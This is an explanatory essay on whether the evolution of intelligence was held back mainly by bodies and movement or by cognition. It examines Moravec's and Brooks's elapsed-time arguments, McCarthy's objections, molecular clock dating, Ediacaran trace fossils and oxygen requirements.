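# What Held Back the Evolution of Intelligence: Bodies and Movement, or Thinking?

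## What a bottleneck in the evolution of intelligence is

Life on Earth is about four billion years old. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, reports tenuous signs of life in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago. Working mainly from genes, Moody and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, date the ancestor of everything now alive to about 4.2 billion years ago. Every animal with a complex brain is a bilaterian, a member of the group with left-right symmetry that includes insects, octopuses and vertebrates. Bilaterians go back perhaps 600 million years, the figure that Coombs and Trestman adopt in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*. Intelligence that builds technology arose within the last few million years at most and,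 as far as anyone knows, only in the human lineage.

Why did it take so long? One answer, which the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks made well known, is that the hard part was building bodies that sense and move, and that reasoning came easily afterwards. Rival answers put the delay in thinking itself, in the expense of brains, or in a planet that could not yet support large, active animals. Each of these answers names a bottleneck, meaning a step or condition that accounts for a large part of the delay before intelligence evolved. (Geneticists use the same word for a crash in the size of a population, which is a different matter.)

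### Why a trait can be late

Under a rare-innovation constraint, a trait evolves late because the right mutations rarely occur, or rarely occur together. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski set up twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Their broth contained citrate from the first day, but the species normally cannot use citrate as food when oxygen is present. Only one population gained the ability, after about 31,500 generations.

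An environmental constraint is a condition outside the organism that holds a trait back. Trout will not establish themselves in a stagnant pond, however often someone stocks it, until the water has enough oxygen. A lack of oxygen may have been a similar constraint across the whole early Earth. Westall lists large amounts of free oxygen among the few chemical ingredients microbes use for energy today that the early Earth lacked.

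A trait can be within evolutionary reach but still be held back because it takes more resources than its benefits justify. Birds that settle on islands without predators have repeatedly lost flight. Their ancestors could fly, but wings and flight muscles take food to build and maintain, and they bring little benefit on such islands. Large brains may have evolved late for the same reason. Constraints can also work together, since more oxygen permits a faster metabolism, which may allow the body to support an organ that uses a lot of energy.

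The length of a delay does not show which constraint caused it. A trait could be missing for three billion years and then appear for several reasons. If it was a rare innovation with a constant chance *h* of arising in any year, the probability that it is still missing after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). A step with an average waiting time of one billion years would still be missing after three billion in about 5 per cent of cases, so a single observed wait gives only a rough estimate of the average. If the environment was the obstacle, *h* was close to zero until conditions changed and may have been high afterwards, and the innovation itself could have been easy. If the trait's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, mutants with it may have appeared all along, but had fewer offspring than their neighbours and died out without leaving fossils. The delay might also have been a long series of steps,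 none of them slow. In every case, the fossil record would show the trait as absent and then present. The elapsed-time argument, which infers that what took evolution longest was hardest, therefore needs support from other evidence.

### Bodies, control and cognition

Mobility is an animal's ability to move through its surroundings under its own control. A tuna is mobile, but an adult barnacle is not, because it cannot leave its rock. Sensorimotor control means using the senses to guide movement and using movement to gain information. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the octopus, which bobs its head so that the shift in its view helps it judge distance.

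Embodiment means that an animal's abilities depend on its body, its senses and how it interacts with its surroundings. Barton and Barrett illustrate this in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* with a classic test of human infants. An experimenter hides a toy several times in one place, then hides it in another while the baby watches. Young babies often still reach for the first place. A baby who fails can pass if the experimenter attaches weights to its arms during part of the test, or stands it up instead of sitting it down. Neither change should affect the result if the test measures only a concept in the baby's head.

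Cognition here means learning, memory, planning and reasoning that go beyond an immediate response to a stimulus, but researchers define it in different ways. Bayne and colleagues, a group of eleven, each explained what the word means to them, and they disagreed. Richard Byrne includes all acquisition, storage, retrieval and processing of information. Tim Bayne reserves the term for processes that involve concepts, which an animal must be able to recombine and to use when the things they refer to are absent. Michael Shadlen looks for "freedom from immediacy", and Bence Ölveczky would consider dropping the term.

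A hunting dragonfly shows how much depends on the choice. According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, species that hunt from a perch succeed in 83 to 97 per cent of their attacks by flying to where the prey will be. Measurements of the head and body in flight suggest that the insect relies on internal models, meaning activity in its nervous system that predicts its own motion and the prey's slightly ahead of time. Vision then corrects for anything unexpected.

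Barbara Webb's contribution to Bayne and colleagues can be used to argue either that the dragonfly's hunt is cognition or that it isn't. She excludes behaviour directed at a goal the animal can currently perceive, including simple tracking, and the dragonfly can see its prey. But she ends with the sentence "Cognition is the ability to use a model", and the dragonfly appears to use one. Webb has in mind planning, in which an animal looks ahead through alternative series of actions, and there is no need to assume that a dragonfly does this. The hunt is cognition under Byrne's definition but probably not under Shadlen's.

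Interception does not even require a prediction. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation*, filmed a 6 mm robber fly and a 4 mm killer fly at 1,000 frames per second and compared their flights with simulations of three simple steering rules. Only proportional navigation, a rule also found in guided missiles, reproduced the timing and size of the turns:

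rate of turn of the fly at time *t* = *N* × rate of rotation of the line of sight at time *t* − *τ*

The line of sight is the line from hunter to target, *N* is a fixed gain and *τ* is the reaction delay. The rule works because two moving bodies are on a collision course whenever the distance between them shrinks and the direction from one to the other stays constant. A fly that turns to cancel any rotation of that line will meet its prey without estimating the prey's size, distance or future path. The robber fly's flights fitted a gain of about 3 and a delay of 28 milliseconds, while the killer fly's fitted a gain of 1.5 and a delay of 18 milliseconds. The flight path alone may not reveal which mechanism an animal uses, since dragonfly trajectories match proportional navigation no better than they match several other strategies.

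Anatomy doesn't cleanly separate cognition from sensorimotor control either. Barton and Barrett point out that visual regions of the human cortex beyond the primary visual area also take part in working memory and in handling numbers, and they conclude that the division between cognition and sensorimotor control is a mistake. If they are right, it makes less sense to ask whether bodies or thinking was harder to evolve, because an animal that evolved better control of its body was also evolving cognition. The question is still usable if we count steering by what the animal currently senses as sensorimotor control, even when a short-range prediction assists it. The dragonfly is then a borderline case of sensorimotor control.

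### How biologists date and count origins

A phylogeny is a tree of descent that biologists build by comparing the DNA and anatomy of species and grouping those that share changes which others lack. The point where two branches meet represents the last common ancestor of all the species on them. If two living groups share a trait, either their last common ancestor already had it or the groups acquired it separately, which is called convergent evolution. Checking whether relatives on the branches in between also have the trait helps biologists tell which happened.

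Sea anemones, insects and vertebrates all have separate neurons that connect at synapses, and *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* infers that their common ancestor may have been the first to have them. Coombs and Trestman, by contrast, find complex brains in only three of about 34 bilaterian phyla (the major divisions of animals), and among molluscs in only one of eight classes, the one that includes octopuses. If the common ancestor of those three phyla had a complex brain, many lineages must have lost it, so three separate origins are a simpler explanation.

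Whether simpler brains arose once or several times is still an open question. Similar genes mark out the regions of the developing brain in worms, arthropods and vertebrates, which suggests that they inherited this pattern from a common ancestor. *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* argues for one origin. But *The brain regulatory program predates central nervous system evolution* describes a comparable gene pattern in a sea anemone, which has a nerve net but no brain. The pattern is therefore older than brains, so it cannot show on its own that brains share an origin. *Revisiting nerve nets*, a July 2026 review, gives arguments for both positions.

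Biologists start with fossils to date a group, but a fossil gives only a minimum age, because a group is always older than its oldest known fossil. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, explain that two lineages first separate genetically and only later accumulate differences in form. Those differences must also be of a kind that fossilises and that an expert can recognise.

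Molecular clocks estimate the missing part. After two lineages split, their DNA diverges. If each lineage changes at a rate *μ*, the difference after a time *t* is *d* = 2*μt*. Suppose fossils date one split to 100 million years ago and the two species differ at 10 per cent of the sites compared. Each lineage then changes by 0.05 per cent per million years, and at that rate another pair that differs at 30 per cent of sites split about 300 million years ago. Real analyses let the rate vary from branch to branch and use many dated splits at once; Carlisle and colleagues used 46.

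Each dated split needs a minimum age and usually also a maximum. The maximum is the problem, because it is inferred from missing fossils. If rocks could have preserved the animals but contain none, that suggests the animals did not yet exist. Carlisle and colleagues took their maxima from two Chinese deposits, Lantian and Weng'an, whose ages they put at about 602 and 587 million years, and dated the bilaterians to between 578 and 568 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, changed only the maximum. They dated the bilaterians to 667 million years ago using a maximum from rocks about 751 million years old, and to 692 million years ago using one from rocks about 830 million years old.

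They also give a reason to distrust the younger ceiling. A deposit in Mongolia resembles Weng'an in its preservation and microfossils and also contains no definite animals, but it formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals undoubtedly existed. So the absence of animals from Weng'an is weak evidence that none existed at the time. The objection is a good one, and it leaves the date of the bilaterians' origin uncertain by about a hundred million years.

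Counting how many times a trait evolved independently helps where dating is weak. If the expected number of origins across all the lineages that could have acquired a trait were 0.01, the chance of three or more independent origins would be about one in six million. If the expected number were three, the chance would be more than half. Convergence is therefore good evidence that a trait was not very improbable, given what the lineages had already inherited. Octopuses and crows, for example, both inherited neurons. The traits must also be really alike, since similar behaviour can rest on different mechanisms, as the hunting insects show. A single origin is harder to interpret when it produced the observers themselves, because of an observation selection effect: on a planet where it never happened, nobody would be there to count.

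### What to expect if each view is right

| If the bottleneck was… | Timing | Number of origins | Brains and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| bodies that sense and move | long delay before mobility, short delay after it | cognition arises repeatedly among mobile animals | no special relation |
| cognition itself | long delay after mobility | very few origins, although many lineages are mobile | a rich energy supply is not enough |
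| the cost of brains | delay lasts until energy becomes cheaper or brains earn more | repeated origins, and repeated losses | brains grow where energy is plentiful and shrink where it is scarce |
| the environment | delay ends soon after outside conditions change | several lineages change at about the same time | a change in supply, such as oxygen, comes first |

Some findings would fit more than one row. We would expect a long delay before mobility if bodies were hard to build, but also if the sea held too little oxygen for active animals. Which explanation fits better depends partly on when animals first appeared, which is disputed. Carlisle and colleagues note that their young dates for the first animals coincide with the oxygenation of the oceans, which is consistent with an environmental constraint. Lole Durbin and colleagues favour an origin between 800 and 700 million years ago, which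 would mean that animals existed for more than a hundred million years before they left definite fossils. In that case, either something in their environment held them back, or bodies capable of vigorous movement were slow to evolve even after animals appeared.

If several lineages evolved learning and planning separately, that level of cognition was not a rare innovation, but bodies, environment and the resources that intelligence requires all remain possible explanations for why it took so long to appear. Human-level intelligence might still have been hard to evolve. Problem-solving like that of crows could be common wherever animals move well, while technological intelligence depended on a further step that only one lineage has taken.

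## The argument that movement and perception were the hard part

In the 1970s Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford, was trying to make a camera-guided robot called the Cart cross a room. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalled that the Cart moved a metre at a time and needed about 15 minutes of computation before each move, so crossing a large room took about five hours. Chess programs of the period played at a good amateur level. Moravec looked to animals for an explanation of this contrast and a reason to keep building robots that move. Rodney Brooks, who was also at Stanford and later built robots at MIT, used the same material to make an argument about time.

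### Intelligence in animals that move

Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), ends with an appendix on evolution. In it, he writes that large mobile animals are almost the only natural systems with the abilities AI researchers want. No plant has imaging eyes or a complex nervous system, and according to Moravec, neither does any sessile animal (one that stays fixed in one place). Insects move well but remain limited, which he attributes to a minimum size for nerve cells.

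He then names three lineages in which intelligence and movement go together. In vertebrates, imaging eyes and a moderate-sized brain appeared at about the same time as the backbone, in swimming ancestors of fish. Brain size changed little in amphibians and reptiles, which Moravec describes as slow, but rose sharply in the more mobile mammals. Birds also descend from reptiles, and he thinks several species are as intelligent as all but the smartest mammals. Most molluscs are slow and nearly blind, but cephalopods, the molluscs that include octopuses and squid, are fast and have good eyes and large brains. The last ancestor they share with vertebrates was a worm-like creature with a few neurons.

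Four years earlier, Moravec (1976) had roughly quantified the pattern in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He estimated that about a hundred neurons are enough for most sessile animals, a thousand for a slug and a million for a bee, and that animals whose behaviour comes near to ours have around a hundred billion.

These cases are not fully independent, because birds and mammals both inherited imaging eyes and a vertebrate brain from fish. The list therefore contains two independent origins of good eyes with a sizeable brain, and three lineages in which brains later grew much larger. Moravec also needs body size to explain the insects and slowness to explain the reptiles. He has found a link between intelligence and being large and active, with movement as one part of it.

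He attributes the link to variety. An animal fixed in one place meets much the same conditions every day, so a response specialised for them will beat a general one. An animal that travels keeps meeting new situations, which makes general methods worth having. *Robots That Rove* also cites danger, since a wrong action is more likely to kill a roaming animal, which can walk off a cliff.

Moravec saw the same pressure in robotics. A robot arm on an assembly line handles nearly identical parts, so special grippers and sensors are worthwhile. A vehicle on rough ground cannot control its position precisely, and a special gripper is of little use to it because the next object could be anything. The comparison makes his mechanism plausible by showing why general methods would be useful to a moving animal, but it doesn't show how likely they were to arise. Engineers can adopt a general method as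 soon as they see the need for one, but animals can evolve one only if the right mutations occur.

### The original paradox

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec wrote that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this version of the observation Moravec's paradox.

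The 1970s essay classed one kind of reasoning as hard, along with sight and hearing. The later version instead contrasted reasoning with perception and movement, and in *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec concluded that reasoning is much the easier of the two "in an absolute sense".

Moravec's first explanation for the difficulty was the amount of processing that perception takes. In 1976 he estimated that the eye handles about ten images a second, and that the visual part of the cortex is thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each image. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation on an image of a million points. It was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to about 100,000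 because a computer can skip some of the work.

If Moravec was right, seeing takes a lot of machinery but not an especially clever design. An animal could then evolve the neurons, but it would have to eat enough to run them. In 1976 Moravec suggested that since intelligence had evolved more than once, it might be easier to build than people assumed, given enough computing power.

John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford AI laboratory, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He pointed out that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to show a program that interpreted pictures well but slowly, and nobody had one. So perception was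 hard partly because nobody had yet found the methods it needed, and not only because it took so much processing.

### Brooks's timeline

Brooks wrote *Intelligence without Representation* in 1987 and published it in 1991. He asked readers to consider how long different stages of evolution took, and listed when various groups appeared. The right-hand column below is calculated from his dates by division.

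| Event | Brooks's date (million years ago) | Share of the time since the first cells that had already passed |
|---|---|---|
| single cells | 3,500 | 0% |
| photosynthetic plants | 2,500 | 29% |
| fish and vertebrates | 550 | 84% |
| insects | 450 | 87% |
| reptiles | 370 | 89% |
| mammals | 250 | 93% |
| primates | 120 | 97% |
| immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 | 99.5% |
| humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 | 99.9% |

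In the table, agriculture appears 10,000 or 19,000 years ago (copies of the paper differ) and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Biologists have since revised several of the older dates, but the corrections would not change the table's overall pattern.

Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are all "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By "essence" he meant the ability to move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. He thought this was the much harder part of intelligence and had taken up most of evolution's time.

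He also believed that mobility and sharp vision are a necessary basis for intelligence, and he cited Moravec in support. People often confuse this with the claim that these abilities were hard to evolve, which needs different evidence. Mobility could be necessary for intelligence and still have been easy to evolve, just as novelists need to know an alphabet but good novels are rare for other reasons.

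Moravec's comparison of animals supports the claim that mobility is necessary for intelligence, at least for intelligence that evolves. It gives little support to the claim that mobility was hard to evolve, and may even count against it. If cephalopods evolved from slow molluscs into fast animals, and vertebrates became fast swimmers separately, then active movement arose more than once among animals that already had muscles and nerves, so it is unlikely to have been a rare innovation.

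Critics also dispute the claim of necessity as it applies to machines. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks that AI research does not need robots, because operating systems and databases are also real environments in which a program can act.

### From elapsed time to difficulty

Brooks's conclusion about difficulty rests on the elapsed-time argument. Written out in full, it has four premises:

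1. Cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and animals that sense and move appeared about three billion years later.
2. During those three billion years, evolution was working out how to sense and move.
3. Reason and language appeared within the last few million years, soon after the bodies they depend on.
4. The longer evolution takes to produce an ability, the harder that ability is.

It would follow that sensing and moving were hard, and that reason and language were easy once animals could do both.

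A bigger problem than the dates is that most of the long wait seems to have passed before any animal had a nerve cell. On Brooks's figures, 2.95 billion years passed between the first cells and the first fish. He gives no date for the first nervous system, but Moravec's 1978 chart puts the first neuron at one billion years ago. If that date is right, 2.5 billion of the 2.95 billion years, or 85 per cent, came before the first neuron. The share would be larger if neurons are not much older than the first bilaterians, which current estimates put nearer to 600 million years ago.

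For most of the long delay there were no animals, so it was not time spent on animal movement. McCarthy noticed this in the same 1976 comments, eleven years before Brooks wrote. He remarked that most of evolution's time had apparently gone to the lower levels, perhaps even to the prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria) before sex existed. Jordanous (2020) overlooks this in a history of Brooks's paper that shares its title, *Intelligence without Representation*. Jordanous contrasts the 5,000 years of writing with 3.5 billion years for "being and reacting", which attributes the whole history of life, including the 550 million years after the first fish, to that one achievement.

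Brooks's account of a long struggle with movement followed by quick progress to reasoning doesn't fit the timeline, whether or not bacteria count as having the essence of intelligence. A defender of Brooks could count them, because *E. coli* swims towards food by following chemical traces in the water, which fits his description of being and reacting quite well. But the essence may then have existed more than two billion years before the first animal, and reasoning was extremely slow to follow. If the essence is instead what a fish can do, most of the delay came before there were any animals.

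The result changes again if we count only the history of animals. Moravec's date for the first neuron is 450 million years before Brooks's date for the first fish, which is almost 550 million years before humans. If longer means harder, getting from a fish to a human was harder than getting from a neuron to a fish. A more recent date for the first neuron would make the difference larger.

Bodies kept improving after the first fish, gaining legs, hands and better eyes, so a defender could rightly reply that much of the 550 million years went into movement and perception. However, brains, bodies and senses all changed during the same years, so a timeline cannot show how many of those years to attribute to each.

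### Why a long wait need not mean a hard step

Even with better dates, a longer wait would not necessarily mean a harder step. As we have seen, a single wait gives only a rough estimate of a step's average waiting time. Natural selection also favours whatever leaves more offspring now, without aiming at future abilities. A woman who first drives at sixty because she never needed a car before has not spent sixty years learning to drive. Similarly, two billion years of microbes were not two billion years of failed attempts at an eye or a limb. This objection applies to every ability on Brooks's list, so the late arrival of reasoning does not show that reasoning was hard either.

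Later steps also build on earlier ones. In his 1976 essays, Moravec gave a simple account of why this matters. The number of attempts needed to find the best arrangement of parts by trial grows exponentially with the number of parts. With 30 parts that can each take one of two forms, there are 2³⁰ arrangements, or about a billion. If the parts can be settled ten at a time and the three finished units then combined, the search takes only about 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 attempts, plus a small number for the overall plan. The effort at each stage depends on how much that stage adds, and hardly at all on how impressive the finished product is.

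Human reasoning may have evolved quickly, then, because it was a small addition to an already complex animal. This agrees with Brooks's claim that reason is simple once the rest is available, but it makes reasoning easy only for a lineage that has already evolved everything reasoning depends on. Moravec's arithmetic also leaves out the condition that each group of ten parts must benefit the animal by itself, because selection cannot preserve a finished unit for later use. If a group has no such benefit, the shortcut is unavailable and the long search is still necessary.

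Finally, the amount of trial and error in a year of evolution has varied. Lenski's *E. coli* took 31,500 generations, or roughly fifteen years, to evolve the ability to use citrate. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take nearly 800,000 years, with far fewer individuals in each. Counted in trials instead of years, the microbial steps look harder than Brooks's timeline suggests and the last steps towards humans look easier, which favours his argument.

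The correction is complicated, though, because the value of each trial also changed. Moravec himself argued that evolution has repeatedly produced ways of speeding itself up, including sex. A sexual species can combine useful mutations that arose in different individuals, whereas in a lineage without any exchange of genes, they have to arise one after another.

The newest items on Brooks's timeline, agriculture, writing and expert knowledge, are inventions that people taught one another, not products of natural selection. Moravec estimated that this cultural evolution develops new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biological evolution. How quickly people went from farming to writing is therefore almost no evidence of how hard it was to evolve a brain capable of either.

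### What evolution could not try

McCarthy's best-known objection in the 1976 exchange was to Moravec's argument about neurons. Moravec had argued that nerve cells are a better medium for complex behaviour than hormones, because they send signals to particular places and so fit more variety into the same volume. As evidence, he said that all animals more than a few cells in size have them. (Sponges are an exception.) McCarthy called the argument from animals fallacious, writing that animal minds evolved and that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

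He added that he might have misunderstood, and that Moravec might only be comparing neurons with hormones, which also evolved. That does seem to be what Moravec meant, so the objection largely doesn't apply to his claim. It is a stronger objection to the argument from mobility. All the intelligent animals we know of come from mobile ancestors, but those ancestors all had to survive and breed, so their history shows which routes were open to a process with that restriction. An engineer can build something that is useless until the last part is in place. An ability that was hard to evolve may therefore be easy to build, or the reverse, and an intelligent machine might not need to move even if no sessile animal will ever evolve intelligence.

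### Old skills may be complex without having been rare

Moravec gave a better version of the argument in *Mind Children*, based on how long each skill has existed. Brooks's version is based on how long each skill took to appear. Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought, "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, restates the idea as an expectation that the oldest skills will be the hardest to reproduce in machines.

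Suppose selection adds one useful refinement to a skill every 10,000 years. A billion-year-old skill would then have 100,000 refinements, and a 100,000-year-old skill would have ten. No single refinement has to be improbable, and the skill's simple beginnings may have arisen easily and often. An eye, for example, could start as a patch of light-sensitive cells. But the accumulated result would be hard to copy. This version of the argument avoids most of the trouble with Brooks's timeline, because it doesn't rely on the three billion years of microbes or assume that evolution was aiming at something.

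The steady rate is only an assumption. Selection also preserves designs that already work, so an old trait may have changed little for most of its history. Age alone is therefore weak evidence of complexity. Moravec's estimate of how much processing the visual system does is more direct evidence. Even if he was wrong about what that much processing would achieve in a computer, a large part of the brain is at work whenever a person looks at a room, and the person is aware of almost none of that work. Whether the old skills have been harder to build into machines is a separate question.

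The refinement argument explains why seeing and walking might be hard to copy, but it does not by itself explain why intelligence came late. It could explain the delay only if reasoning could not begin until sensorimotor abilities had reached a certain level. Moravec believed something like this, since he thought reasoning works only because older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. The delay would then come from the large number of steps, none of them especially slow.

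The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses this dependence against him in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He finds the evolutionary story highly dubious, and speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that anything could learn without the older machinery. If he is right, the late arrival of reasoning does not make it easy, because even if it developed quickly, it could not have developed without that machinery.

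## The fossil timeline of movement, eyes and brains

Brooks's list of dates is almost forty years old and omits the first animals that moved about, the step his argument depends on most. The table below gives current dates, each a minimum age based on the oldest reasonably secure evidence.

| First appearance of… | Million years ago | Kind of evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| life | 3,500 | traces of microbes in rocks | doubtful signs at 3,800–3,700; genes suggest 4,200 |
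| eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus) | 1,670–1,630 | microscopic fossils | oldest fossils from a surviving group are only 1,060–1,030 |
| animals | about 575 | impressions of soft bodies | possible sponge molecules at 660–640; molecular clocks suggest up to 800 |
| bilaterian trails | 560–550 | trace fossils | simpler animals may have made some; clocks put bilaterians anywhere from 692 to 568 |
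| burrows in three dimensions | 550–543 | trace fossils, dated with volcanic ash | few sites have precise dates |
| image-forming eyes | about 520 | compound eyes of trilobites; camera-type eyes of early fish | soft eyes rarely fossilise |
| vertebrates | about 518 | whole-body fossils | older ones may have left no fossils |
| animals living on land | about 425 | fossils of millipede relatives | tracks suggest earlier visits |
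| mammals | a little over 200 | teeth and skulls | depends on where one draws the line with their reptile-like ancestors |
| birds | about 150 | skeletons with feathers | depends on which feathered dinosaurs count as birds |
| primates | about 56 | teeth and skeletons | possible relatives at about 66 |

The dates for eukaryotes come from *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), in which Mills, Macalady and colleagues chose the least disputed evidence.

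If these dates are right, 84 per cent of life's history had passed before animals left trails on the seabed. Image-forming eyes appeared within the next 40 million years or so, which is 1 per cent of the total, and the other 15 per cent has passed since then.

The middle interval is the least certain, because very small animals could have crept over the mud for a long time without marking it. If bilaterians are 692 million years old, the earliest date that Lole Durbin and colleagues obtained, and if they moved from the start, eyes appeared about 170 million years later, which is still only 5 per cent of life's history.

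### Trails and burrows

A trace fossil is a mark that a living animal left in sediment, such as a trail or a burrow. Soft bodies usually rot before they fossilise, but a groove in mud can fill with other sediment and harden, so trace fossils are the main evidence of the first animals that moved. They also formed where the animal lived, whereas currents can carry a dead body a long way.

Definite signs that animals disturbed the seabed begin after about 560 million years ago, according to *Advent of three-dimensional sediment exploration reveals Ediacaran-Cambrian ecosystem transition* (Chen and Liu, 2025). The first are horizontal trails on the surface, and animals as simple as sea anemones may have made some of them. *Ikaria*, a small fossil from South Australia with a distinct front and rear, is a better candidate for a bilaterian. Its size and shape match those palaeontologists had predicted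 for the maker of one common type of simple trail. After about 555 million years ago, trails became more numerous and complex around the world.

Chen and Liu studied the next stage in rocks from South China that are about 550 to 543 million years old. By then, some animals were digging down as well as horizontally. Eleven of the specimens belong to *Treptichnus*, a burrow made of short connected segments, often in a zigzag. Each segment appears to be a separate probe for food, and some of the burrows are more than 2 cm deep.

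A burrow called *Lamonte* is far more common at the site and covers 20 to 40 per cent of some rock surfaces. It has a horizontal tunnel connected to a vertical shaft, and sometimes to tracks on the surface. Chen and Liu think one animal made all three parts as it fed beneath the microbial mat that covered the seabed, sheltered in the shaft and travelled over the mat. Other researchers think the burrows stayed within the mats and never entered the sediment below. Chen and Liu reply that the shafts cut through several mats and go deeper than the tunnels.

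The shape of a burrow can also narrow down what made it. *Lamonte*'s tunnel has two parallel lobes, which suggests an animal with matching left and right sides. *Himatiichnus mangano igen. et isp. nov., a scalidophoran trace fossil* describes a burrow from Namibia, about 539.8 million years old, with scratches along its length and lines across it. A worm with a ring of projections at its front end and a ringed trunk would leave both marks as it pushed through the sediment. Priapulids, a living group of marine worms, have bodies like this.

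Few traces are this informative, because very different animals can make similar burrows. Priapulids and insect larvae can both make burrows like *Treptichnus* today, and there were no insects in the Ediacaran period (about 635 to 539 million years ago).

### Measuring the path

Some recent studies measure the path an animal left instead of looking for marks of its anatomy. Zekun Wang of the Natural History Museum in London and three co-authors compared more than 170 trace fossils with the tracks of living arthropods, snails and worms. Ashworth explains the reasoning in *Complex animals living millions of years before the Cambrian Explosion*. A long, thin animal such as a snake cannot turn sharply on the spot, so a track with abrupt corners must come from a shorter or rounder body. An animal that senses food from a distance can head towards it, while one that senses only what it touches has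 to wander until it finds some.

The team found three groups of fossil tracks. Tracks from about 550 million years ago have many abrupt turns, and their makers were probably short, round animals with limited senses. These animals may have moved using tiny hairs or by extending parts of their bodies, as an amoeba does. Smoother tracks appear around 545 million years ago and resemble those of living slugs, snails and horseshoe crabs. Entirely smooth tracks like those of modern worms appear at about the same time.

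Wang and Miguez-Salas (2025), in *Quantitative decoding of Ediacaran locomotory trace fossil morphologies*, went on to estimate the length of the bodies. They used a quantity called the integral scale, which measures how far along a path its course remains correlated with itself. In its standard form the integral scale is

*L* = ∫₀^∞ *C*(*s*) d*s*

where *C*(*s*) is the correlation between two points a distance *s* apart along the path. *C* is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards zero as they separate. If it falls as e^(−*s*/2), with *s* in centimetres, then *L* is 2 cm. A path that wanders more has a smaller *L*.

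In the tracks Wang and Miguez-Salas analysed, *L* was proportional to the length of the structure that produced the movement. That structure cannot be longer than the whole animal, so the calculation gives a minimum body length. For example, a 5 mm wide trail left by an animal at least 40 mm long would imply a body at least eight times as long as it was wide. They found clear evidence of slender bodies in tracks made after about 545 million years ago, with minimum length-to-width ratios that gradually rose to between 4 and 12. Such bodies have a definite front end, where it is useful to concentrate senses.

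A third measure treats a trail as a mixture of waves, much as a sound is a mixture of pitches. A trail that combines broad curves with tight turns contains a wide range of wavelengths, or a large bandwidth. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Quantifying navigational capacity in trace fossils using spectral bandwidths*, found that the way an animal moves strongly affects the bandwidth of its trail, and that animals with legs or other appendages leave the trails with the highest bandwidths. Their fossils suggest that creeping came first and that movement by coordinated waves of muscle followed soon after.

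We can learn more about bodies than about senses from these methods. A smooth trail could come from an animal that sensed its food from far away, or from one that was too long to turn sharply. Wang and Chen also found that bandwidth can be reduced by stiff sediment, deep burrowing, or a mismatch between an animal's sensory range and the spacing of what it is looking for. An animal with good senses might therefore leave a low-bandwidth trail. But the evidence that bodies and movement changed between 550 and 540 million years ago is fairly convincing, because the measurements agree with the new burrows. Control over movement improved within about ten million years, which is quick compared with how long animals took to appear.

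### How much oxygen animals needed

Animals may have started moving late because the sea held too little oxygen. An animal gets 18 times as much energy from a given amount of glucose with oxygen as without it, as Rytkönen (2018) explains in *Oxygen and early animals*.

Earth's air had almost no free oxygen until some time between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. Mills and colleagues report that most estimates for the long period that followed put oxygen at a minimum of 1 to 10 per cent of today's level, although 0.05 to 1 per cent is also possible. Oxygen settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

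The table compares how much oxygen different organisms, and fire, need. Mills and colleagues give the figures for eukaryotic cells, people and fire, and *A tectonically driven Ediacaran oxygenation event* gives those for sponges and *Dickinsonia*. The figure for the ancestor of living animals comes from *The last common ancestor of animals lacked the HIF pathway*, a study of the genes that most animals use to respond to low oxygen.

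| Organism or activity | Oxygen needed (% of today's level) |
|---|---|
| first eukaryotic cells | 0.001–0.4 |
| last common ancestor of living animals | 0.25, perhaps less |
| sponges | 0.5–4 |
| *Dickinsonia*, a thin, flat Ediacaran animal | 1–6 |
| permanent human settlement | 53–59 |
| open fire | about 88 |

If oxygen was at 1 to 10 per cent, there was enough for the simplest animals hundreds of millions of years before they left any fossils, and something else held them back. If it was closer to 0.1 per cent, a lack of oxygen could have held them back. *Oxygen regulation in the earliest animals*, a 2026 study of living sponges, places the origin of sponges 800 to 750 million years ago, when oxygen may have been anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent. Even 1 per cent would be enough for some sponges.

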